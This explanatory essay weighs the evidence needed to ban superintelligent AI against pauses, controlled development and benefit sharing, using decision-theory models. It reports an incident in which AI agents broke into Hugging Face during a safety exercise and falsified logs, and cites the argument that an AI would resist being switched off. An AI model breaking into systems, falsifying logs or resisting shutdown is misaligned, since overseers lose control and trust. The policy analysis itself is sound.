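# What evidence would justify banning AI development, and how the case for a ban compares with controlled development and shared benefits

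## What is being proposed, and what a threshold of evidence is

The debate over banning AI development concerns the most powerful systems that companies are building or hope to build. Some scientists, campaigners and legislators want governments to prohibit these systems because they fear the systems could escape human control and kill much or all of humanity. Others want development to continue under safety conditions, and some of them also want states to share the benefits. The two camps disagree about how dangerous the technology is and, less openly, about how much evidence of danger would justify stopping it.

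### Joy's argument for giving up technologies

Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, set out a version of the case for stopping in the magazine Wired in April 2000, before today's AI systems existed. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) discusses genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines and materials at the scale of atoms) and robotics, in which Joy included intelligent machines. He thought advances in computing might make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. His main worry about all three fields was self-replication, because a microbe or robot that copies itself can turn one mistake into many, while a bomb explodes only once. He also expected the new technologies to require little beyond knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information. A small group or a single person could therefore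 do damage on a scale that had once taken a government.

Joy reached his conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. He rejected leaving Earth because it would abandon most of humanity and the dangers might follow the colonists. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a defensive layer of nanomachines, a sort of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy answered that it could attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He held that nobody could build a defence against robotics and genetic engineering in time, and that building one would be at least as dangerous as the threat. That left relinquishment, by which he meant holding back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

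Joy acknowledged that the three fields promised cures for most diseases, longer lives and very cheap solar power. He also expected that giving them up would be hard to police. Verification, which means checking that the other parties to an agreement comply, gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles permitted work. Nuclear tests can be detected by the radioactivity they leave, but work in commercial laboratories leaves no trace that is as easy to measure. Joy therefore expected verification to require inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets, and engineers willing to blow the whistle on their employers.

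Critics responded quickly. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, a philosopher called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had studied the matter. Joy's argument by elimination also works only if his list of options is complete, and he did not separately consider development in stages, with a check at each stage and a halt if the check fails. He accepted something close to this for golden rice, a crop with added vitamin A, which he thought was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care. He gave a reason why a nanotechnological shield might harm its makers, but for shields in the other two fields he said only that similar difficulties apply.

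Today's AI only partly fits Joy's description. Training a leading model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, so the work is easier to detect than he feared and, in that respect, closer to nuclear weapons development. But the work is commercial, as he predicted, and anyone who obtains a finished model's files can copy them.

### Superintelligence, loss of control and misuse

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. At present these are large models that write, program and, when set up as "agents", carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, from research to persuasion to strategy. Nobody has yet shown such a system. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that President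 Trump ordered the US executive branch on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence". The term can now mislead readers of the news, because the official usage includes ordinary chatbots.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control with no clear way to regain it. It could happen if a system pursues goals its developers did not intend and resists correction. It could also happen without resistance. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", described people handing more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until society depends on them so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy called Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people, criminally insane, but quoted the passage because he found some merit in its reasoning.

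Misuse, by contrast, occurs when a system does what its user wants and the user wants to do harm. The standard examples are biological weapons and attacks on power grids or hospitals. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, drew a similar distinction between deliberate attacks and accidents or unexpected behaviour during research, as VOA reported in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. This incident belongs with the accidents, though it was not a full loss of control because people were able to contain the agents.

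Evidence of one danger, such as misuse, does not automatically support a measure against another, such as loss of control. Proof that a current model helps amateurs make pathogens is a reason to restrict who may use it and for what, but a ban on building superintelligence would not affect that model. Some plans for sharing AI's benefits include wider access, which could make misuse more likely without changing the risk of loss of control.

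### Five measures, in order of severity

The proposals differ in what they would stop, what they would leave alone and how the restriction would end.

| Measure | What stops | What continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment | All work towards a chosen kind of AI, perhaps including the research that leads to it | AI of other kinds | Nothing; there is no plan to return |
| Prohibition with conditions for lifting it | Development of a legally defined class of AI | Existing systems, AI outside the class, research on safety | Proof that the conditions hold, for example that developers can keep such a system under control |
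| Pause | New training of frontier AI, or some part of it, by one developer, one state or several | Use of existing models, research on safety | A date or a stated event |
| Controlled development | Any step for which the developer has not met stated safety conditions | Every step that passes the checks | Nothing; the conditions stay in force as development goes on |
| Controlled development with benefit sharing | The same steps | The same work, with a guaranteed part of the access, resources or income going to other states or people | Nothing; the sharing terms stay in force alongside the safety conditions |

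Most people who ask for a ban today, including the sponsors of the recent bills and open letters, want to ban superintelligence or the training of new frontier models. The objection that a ban would take away useful tools, such as software that reads hospital scans or detects bank fraud, therefore does not apply to most of the actual proposals. The stronger objection is that a ban would sacrifice benefits that only more capable systems could deliver, such as faster medical research.

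The order in the table is rough because scope matters as much as the type of measure. "Pause" can describe one company halting a training run for two weeks or fifty states halting all frontier training for twenty years by treaty, though people usually call a long, legally imposed pause a moratorium. "Relinquishment" is used even more loosely. Joy applied it both to the American decision to abandon biological weapons and to the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a plan from the start of the nuclear age for states to hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. Handing work to an agency is a form of control under which the work can continue. Below, "relinquishment" has the narrower meaning of giving up a technology for good, or with no plan to return to it.

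Conditional prohibition and controlled development can both require a developer to show that a superintelligent system would stay under human control, but they differ in when work must stop. Under a prohibition, work towards the system stops immediately and resumes when somebody can show this, whereas under controlled development, work continues until it reaches a step at which the developer cannot. Controlled development therefore produces more knowledge about advanced systems, but it also brings developers much closer to the dangerous one before anybody has to refuse permission. A large part of the dispute is whether that refusal would hold after billions had been spent and with a rival close behind.

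Benefit sharing is one of the mildest proposals because it doesn't stop any additional development. The leading state may still have to give up a lot that it would otherwise keep. Supporters hope that states with a guaranteed share will have less reason to race.

### Risk threshold, evidence threshold and burden of proof

An aviation authority deciding whether to ground a type of aircraft has to settle three matters that people debating AI often conflate. One is its risk threshold, the highest risk it will tolerate. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that this is one fatal crash per million flights. For AI, the risk threshold is the probability of catastrophe above which a measure's benefits outweigh its harms. The authority sets its threshold by weighing lives against the value of flying, and crash investigations cannot determine what it should be.

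If a new type crashes once in its first 500,000 flights, its observed rate is two per million, double the limit. But an aircraft that exactly met the limit would average half a crash in that many flights, and its chance of having at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent, so one crash may well be bad luck. The chance of at least two is 9 per cent, and of at least three 1.4 per cent. The authority's evidence threshold is how small the chance of seeing at least that many crashes from an acceptable aircraft must be before it acts. An authority that requires a chance below 10 per cent grounds the type after the second crash, while one that requires a chance below 5 per cent waits for the third. Both have the same data and tolerate the same risk, and differ only in how strong the evidence must be before they act.

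The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it is after the first crash. The aircraft keeps flying if the authority must show that it is dangerous, but is grounded if the maker must show that it is safe. Aviation uses both rules. A maker must show that a new type is safe before it carries passengers, while an authority that wants to withdraw approval later generally needs grounds for doing so. The same inconclusive evidence can therefore be enough to block a new aircraft but not to ground one already in service.

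The burden can also be impossible to meet if the rules on evidence are too narrow. An aircraft maker would need about three million flights without a crash to show from flights alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the crash rate is below one per million flights. No maker can do that before carrying passengers, so authorities accept engineering analysis and component tests instead.

Superintelligence has no safety record, and nobody could learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone. The evidence therefore has to be indirect: experiments on weaker systems, incidents, theoretical arguments and expert estimates. Joy had only indirect evidence. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity a "better than even chance" of surviving. He also recalled that before the first atomic test in 1945,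 physicists calculated a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere and destroying the world, and went ahead. Leslie's figure is a hundred thousand times larger, but it was a philosopher's judgement about many dangers at once, whereas the physicists based their calculation on known physics. A reader can consistently think that 30 per cent is far above any sane risk threshold and that Leslie's estimate is too poorly supported to act on.

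Joy thought people should proceed with great caution if extinction was "a likely, or even possible, outcome". That is a low evidence threshold, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to build.

People who oppose a ban may have different reasons. One accepts a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and thinks the cures and wealth AI could bring are worth it. Another would never accept a 5 per cent chance but regards the number as guesswork. A third agrees that the evidence is inconclusive and holds that in a free society those who want to forbid something must prove their case. A new experiment showing that models deceive their developers might change the second person's mind. It would do little to persuade the first unless it raised the estimate well above 5 per cent, and the third would ask whether it amounted to proof. The present position in the United States is close to the third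 view. Federal scrutiny of frontier models before release is voluntary, so the burden of proof falls mostly on those who would stop them.

Each measure also needs its own thresholds for how strong the evidence must be, because the consequences of a mistake differ so much. A needless six-month pause would lose six months of progress, while needless relinquishment would lose every benefit the technology would have brought. Failing to stop a system that escapes control may do irreparable harm.

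### Where governments stand in December 2026

The governments of the two leading AI powers have so far agreed to less than any measure in the table. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary, and the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard noted in *US AI accord*. On 3 December the companies agreed to have the team and the auditor in place by the end of the month and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Trump also announced a federal "Super Intelligence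 Force" on 4 October, which has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities. The United States and China announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue that was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but they still had to decide what counts as an incident. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, as Veja reported in *O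 pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of Brookings had called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

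## How much risk outweighs the benefits

Even if superintelligence is dangerous, banning it would have a downside, because people would go on dying of illnesses it might have cured. How much risk is worth taking therefore depends on how much there is to gain. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to work this out. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. The patient may die during surgery but will also die without it, and about 170,000 people already die every day worldwide.

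### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model allows two choices: launch superintelligence immediately or never. It counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes, medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. With a constant death rate, the average time left is one divided by the rate, which here gives about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

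(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The general version also lets the quality of life change. Let m0 and m1 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

Bostrom also tries a much smaller benefit, in which people get 60 years instead of 40, perhaps because ageing proves hard to treat. The death rates are then 1/40 and 1/60, and if the quality of life stays the same, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If it doubles, the threshold rises to 67 per cent.

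The thresholds of 97 and 33 per cent differ only because they assume different lengths of life after success. At 1,400 years, the 40 years that people risk are less than 3 per cent of what they could gain, while at 60 years they are two thirds of it. The formula doesn't include how AI works, so the threshold depends only on medicine and on how people value their lives.

When a reader on the forum LessWrong took the model to mean that a 97 per cent risk was acceptable, Bostrom replied that saying so could be "highly misleading". He said the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and doesn't account for who gets the extra years or whether people value the thousandth year as much as the next one. Most people probably don't, since few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately.

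His later models discount future years, usually at 3 per cent a year. At a discount rate d, the value of remaining life is 1/(m + d) instead of 1/m. Applying a 3 per cent rate to the now-or-never comparison lowers the threshold from 97 to about 44 per cent, even though the assumptions about AI and medicine stay the same.

### When the gain is wealth

Many of the expected benefits of AI are economic, and greater wealth justifies less risk than longer life does. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models a planner who chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of human extinction. As Bostrom summarises the results, the best running time depends heavily on how fast the value of extra wealth declines as people get richer. The tolerable risk is also much greater if AI lowers death rates.

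How much risk is worth taking depends on how quickly the value of extra wealth declines, as a one-off gamble with invented numbers shows. Suppose a year of life is worth five times today's yearly income, and AI would make everyone ten times richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of value, a year of life rises in value from 5 to 5 + ln 10, or 7.3, and the gamble is worth taking up to a risk of 1 − 5/7.3, about 32 per cent. Now suppose the value of extra wealth declines faster, so that an income c times today's adds only 1 − 1/c. A year of life then rises in value to 5.9, and the threshold is 15 per cent. If AI made everyone a thousand times richer instead, the threshold would rise to 58 per cent under the first assumption but only 17 per cent under the second, because there extra income can never add more than 1 to the value of a year. Under the second assumption, people who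 are already comfortable should therefore accept little risk for more money, however much AI might produce.

### Launching later

Most of the measures in the debate, such as a pause or a conditional prohibition, would allow superintelligence to be launched later, so they should be assessed as a choice between launching now and launching later, rather than never. Researchers may make the launch safer in the meantime, but some people who would have benefited will die, and another disaster may strike first. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk from superintelligence falls by more each year than the expected loss from these deaths and other disasters.

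In a 2026 essay written in a personal capacity, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, estimated the background risk. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 per cent, die each year. For existential catastrophes other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, he used 0.1 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent a century. He concluded that even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers completely, another year's delay is worth it if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks each further year of delay could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

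An invented example, not Carlsmith's, shows roughly how long a delay could be worthwhile. Suppose the risk starts at 10 per cent and falls by a fifth each year. The first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points of risk, the fifth removes 0.82 and the sixth removes 0.66. If a year of waiting must remove more than 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile, the delay should last five years. If it must remove more than 0.1, the delay should last fourteen years, and the risk will then be below half a per cent. This is a first approximation, because it treats a death while waiting as being as bad as a death in the catastrophe.

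If the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls at the same pace, the 0.75 per cent figure justifies no delay and the 0.1 per cent figure justifies a four-year delay. Carlsmith, who favours restraint, criticises campaigners who would halt development over a risk of 1 per cent or less and lift the halt only after something like a formal proof of safety. He objects that they do not ask how fast the risk is falling or what else could go wrong during the halt.

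Bostrom's formula for the best launch date gives a very different answer to the 10 per cent example, a wait of about five weeks. He sets the background death rate at 2.5 per cent a year, because a constant rate of one in forty gives a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. But real deaths are concentrated in old age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than 0.8 per cent of the population, so the model overstates the death rate over the next few years by a factor of about three. With a rate of 0.75 per cent, the same formula gives a wait of about five and a half years. The error is smaller for long delays, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but far fewer people would die during a short pause than Bostrom's model implies.

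The delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore lean towards haste. This selection comes from the version without discounting:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
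| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only if safety improves at a moderate pace. If it barely improves, waiting achieves little, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Discounting changes some of the results drastically. At 3 per cent a year, a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent annually justifies waiting 29 years instead of launching immediately, and if the risk isn't falling at all, launching is never justified. Bostrom then adds a doubling in the quality of life and a mild aversion to gambling with one's lifespan. With these additions, a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year justifies waiting 8.4 years, and the launch still carries a 21 per cent risk.

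If safety improves as expected, rerunning such a model a year later gives a recommended wait that is one year shorter. One LessWrong commenter suspected that the recommended wait would stay the same each time, postponing the launch forever, but that would happen only if the risk had not fallen.

### A pause at the end, and tests

Safety research may not progress steadily. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones, but once it does, they can examine the system itself and use its abilities in their work. Bostrom therefore assumes a burst of progress after the system is ready but before anyone deploys it. In his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent for a year, and more slowly after that. On these assumptions, the best pause comes at the end of development, before deployment, and usually lasts between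 a few months and a few years.

In the model, developers should often speed up the earlier work too, if they can. Bostrom sums up the overall strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, if the system would normally arrive in ten years, the risk is 50 per cent now, and ordinary research reduces it by 5 per cent a year, the best launch date is 8.7 years earlier than the default.

The advice to hurry depends on the burst of progress, for which he gives plausible reasons but no data. It also assumes that all the danger arises at launch. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a safety exercise, and a far more capable system could be dangerous while its developers were still examining it.

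In Bostrom's last model, developers no longer know how risky their system is. They start by treating seven levels of risk between 1 and 99 per cent as equally likely, and they run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with an 80 per cent risk fails 80 per cent of the time. Very dangerous systems therefore tend to fail repeatedly, but the tests do little to distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

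The best policy launches early after a run of passed tests and waits after failed ones. It beat the best fixed launch date in all eight scenarios that Bostrom tried, and it could not have done worse, because a decision-maker can always ignore a test. The gain in expected value was small, between 0.06 and 3.6 per cent, partly because the tests were so crude and infrequent. In one scenario testing lengthened the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowered the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another it shortened the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raised the risk.

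This is an argument against a moratorium that ends on a fixed date, but not against a prohibition that ends when developers can demonstrate safety, because lifting it also depends on evidence. As Bostrom points out, tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's 2026 calculations leave out everyone who has yet to be born. Including them can justify much longer delays. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that someone who wants to maximise the total wellbeing of all future people should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a few decades lost at the start hardly matter. On this view, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that another catastrophe comes first. Carlsmith's 0.1 per cent is then the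 relevant background risk, and the example above justifies fourteen years of delay instead of five.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the new paper's focus on existing people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. But Bostrom's 2003 paper had already said that someone concerned only with existing people would have to balance speed against safety. Häggström also accused Bostrom of publishing reckless conclusions under a disclaimer that would let him disown them later, and said the thought of policymakers reading the paper gave him nightmares. In his replies on LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not defend concern for existing people alone as the correct moral view. He regards it as one part of a more complicated view and thinks it useful to see what each part implies.

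Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. That slightly overstates the problem, since under the simple model a gamble is worth taking only if its chance of success is at least about 3 per cent. But a gamble with a 5 per cent chance would have qualified, and if an earlier generation had taken it, probably nobody would be alive today.

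The results change even if people value future generations only modestly. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran its model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date for people alive today is 8 months away, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves about 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent. Under this assumption, an immediate launch was no longer best in any case in the main table, although the extra wait achieves nothing where safety isn't improving.

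Another commenter doubted that most people care about posterity even this much. He pointed to falling birth rates, rising carbon emissions and a survey by Schubert and colleagues whose participants, when asked plainly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The survey is relevant, but birth rates are much weaker evidence, because a couple who want only one child may care a great deal about the world that child will grow old in. Carlsmith regards leaving out future people as a glaring moral omission, and it is hard to disagree when a decision could end the human species.

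### Consent and unequal gains

A patient can refuse an operation, but people who object to an AI launch would still share its risks. Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He would not require everyone's consent, because that would amount to a blanket prohibition. He also suspects, without survey evidence, that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in return for a chance to live to 1,000.

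Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made the related objection on LessWrong that a count of healthy years misses things people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. He also argued that Bostrom's surgery comparison makes the patient's wishes irrelevant and leaves the decision to a planner. Bostrom answered that an analysis of the options can inform the choice no matter who makes it. He added that concern for children favours delay, while concern for ageing parents favours speed.

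His answer is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle who may act on the result. Majority consent doesn't fully settle that either, because a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if everyone else on the ward agrees. A ban also imposes a decision on people without their consent, especially the dying, who might have accepted the gamble.

People with fewer years left to live have reason to accept a higher risk from superintelligence because they have less to lose. If a launch would either kill everyone or add 20 years to each person's life, someone with 10 years left would gain from it when the risk of death is below 67 per cent, while someone with 60 years left would gain only when it is below 25 per cent. Bostrom infers that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off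 should allow one.

That conclusion assumes that the worst off would get the treatment. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter imagined a world in which only about 3,000 billionaires live to 1,400. Average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, lowering the acceptable risk to about 1 in 80,000. For anyone who gets nothing, the acceptable risk is zero, because a launch would only expose them to danger. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others but puts the question outside the scope of his paper. An argument for launching on everyone's behalf has to address it, which gives supporters of development a strong reason to take benefit sharing seriously.

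### Long lives without superintelligence

Superintelligence might succeed without extending anyone's life to 1,400 years. The next table adds this possibility to Bostrom's now-or-never calculation. For each chance that success brings 1,400-year lives, the table shows the highest risk at which launching benefits people now alive. It assumes that success otherwise leaves life as it is.

| Chance that success brings 1,400-year lives | All years count equally | Future years discounted by 3% a year |
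|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

If every year of life counts equally, even a small chance of a very long life justifies a large risk of death. With ordinary discounting of later years, the same doubts about whether the medical benefits will arrive lower the acceptable risk to a few per cent or less. The case for taking very high risks therefore requires either great confidence in the medical benefits or unusually heavy weight on years in the distant future.

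Some people think a life is more or less complete at 70 and that centuries more would add little. Bostrom accepts that this view would make much longer delays worthwhile, but he thinks people hold it because old age today usually involves illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the time they have, but it doesn't show what anyone would risk for another thousand years.

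The threshold also depends on how soon treatments reach patients. Bostrom expects medical advances from AI short of superintelligence to save few lives at first, because new treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. Treatments designed by a superintelligence would face at least some of the same delays, but in his model the death rate drops as soon as the superintelligence is launched. Adding a ten-year lag would lower the discounted threshold from 44 to about 31 per cent.

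Weaker or more specialised AI might achieve much of the medical gain with less danger, and waiting for superintelligence would then do less harm. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that people confidently expect to cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Fifty years of further safety work would then lead to no more deaths than ten years of waiting does now. He also models a case in which the death rate falls, before launch, to the level he expects from superintelligence. If the system is ready today and the risk is 50 per cent, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent.

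One LessWrong commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety research in detail. The complaint is justified, since his main tables assume no breakthrough. Others proposed cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom replied that existing methods may have a reasonable chance of working but hardly anyone uses them. He agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that progress has been slow and hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

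According to Carlsmith, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, proposes that developers stop building systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, and instead build "tool AI" that can provide many of the same benefits. Carlsmith expects this to sacrifice more of the benefits than Aguirre hopes. The size of the loss depends on how far medical research needs systems that can plan and act by themselves, rather than better predictions from specialised software.

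## Deciding when the probabilities are disputed

Bostrom's thresholds are useful only to someone who has an estimate of the risk. Launching might be worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is below 44 per cent, but nobody can measure whether it is 1 per cent or 60. Decision theorists use "risk" for cases where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in roulette, and "uncertainty", or "Knightian uncertainty" after the economist Frank Knight, for cases where people can list the outcomes but have no reliable probabilities for them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, suggests that some of the problems raised by AI may involve Knightian uncertainty. Scholars have proposed several rules for making decisions under such uncertainty, and the rules give different answers about a ban.

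### Precaution and the worst case

The best-known proposal is the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger versions. At the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement of 1998, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, went further and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Precautionary Principles*). Under the Rio version, a government could not dismiss the danger of superintelligence merely because nobody has proved it, while the Wingspread version would also require AI companies to show that their work is safe.

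Neither version settles which measure to take. Some philosophers make that choice using maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Someone following it would choose an option that yields 7 or 6 over one that yields 15 or 5, because 6 is more than 5. That seems absurd if the 15 is 99 per cent likely, so in 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using maximin only under four conditions he adapted from John Rawls.

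Gardiner requires that people have no knowledge of the likelihoods, or only very insecure knowledge. Estimates for superintelligence meet this condition, since all the evidence behind them is indirect. But even insecure knowledge contains information, which maximin ignores. Someone who is confident that the risk is between 1 and 10 per cent would make the same choice under maximin if the range were 50 to 90 per cent.

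The people deciding must also care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. This condition is the hardest for a ban to meet. A healthy person with a comfortable income might regard a world without superintelligence as good enough. A dying patient probably would not, and Bostrom's comparison with surgery implies that nobody should. The economist Jonathan Aldred takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Many people would count extinction as such an outcome, even though they accept small risks of their own death whenever they drive. A temporary halt meets the condition more easily than relinquishment, because it postpones the gains instead of giving them up.

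The option that maximin rules out must have an unacceptable outcome, and extinction is plainly unacceptable. Finally, the threat must be realistic. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the principle seems to agree on this. Another philosopher, David Resnik, asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as analogy or coherence with other knowledge, but doesn't insist on a minimum probability. One such argument for loss of control is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not then achieve the goal. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a ban on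 developing superintelligence more strongly than they support a ban on existing models.

Gardiner thinks that disputes about precaution against climate change are mostly about whether the conditions hold, and the same seems true of AI. *There is no core to precaution* challenges his whole approach. It uses the variety of precautionary practices in navigation to argue that no single rule could capture them all. A captain in fog can slow down, measure the depth or wait for daylight, and governments likewise have cautious options short of a ban.

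A ban has a worst case too. Carlsmith warns that international limits on AI could concentrate power dangerously or give ground to authoritarian regimes. Humanity might also die in a pandemic that superintelligence would have stopped. If extinction is a realistic result of either choice, the worst cases are equally bad and maximin favors neither. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein made this objection more generally, calling strong precaution "literally paralyzing" because every option, including inaction, creates some risk.

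Supporters of a ban can reply that a pandemic could also strike while companies are still developing superintelligence, so only the extra years of exposure count against the ban. They can also improve the ban's worst case by setting a review date, keeping its scope narrow and not putting a single authority in charge. They may well be right that AI is more likely to cause extinction than a ban is, but that argument again depends on comparing probabilities.

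Sunstein himself supports precaution against catastrophes. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he gives three reasons: people sometimes underrate truly catastrophic losses, politicians delay measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and probabilities may be unavailable. The second reason applies less to AI than to climate change if superintelligence is only a few years away. As Druzin, Boute and Ramsden note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Sunstein wants a large margin of safety in such cases but expects regulators to use the least costly means. A ban meets that standard only if milder measures would leave much more of the danger in place. A Lawfare article uses maximin to argue for regulating AI now instead of waiting for better estimates. Regulation is easier to defend than a ban because it sacrifices fewer of the benefits.

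### The costs of the two errors

Maximin ignores what people would lose through a needless ban, but a rival rule, minimax regret, takes this into account. Regret means the gap between the result people get and the best one they could have had, and they choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might not help, but would harm animals that drink there in all three cases. He values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. The worst result is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so under maximin people leave the lake alone. Under minimax regret they treat it, because the largest possible regret is 5 after treatment and 7 after doing nothing. The 7 is the difference between a dead lake and a saved one with some harm to animals.

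With superintelligence, people could regret banning a safe technology or permitting a fatal one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a needless ban costs 10 and a fatal launch costs 100. Minimax regret then favours a ban whatever the probabilities are. If people have even a rough idea of the probability p that superintelligence would be fatal, they can do better. The expected loss is 100p from permitting it and 10(1 − p) from banning it, so a ban is better when

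100p > 10(1 − p),

that is, when p is above 10/110, or about 9 per cent. Only the ratio of the two losses matters. If a catastrophe is R times as bad as a needless ban, the risk threshold is 1/(1 + R).

| R | Risk threshold for a ban | Evidence needed if the starting estimate is 1% | Evidence needed if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99 to 1 | 999 to 1 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
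| 100 | 1.0% | None | 10 to 1 |
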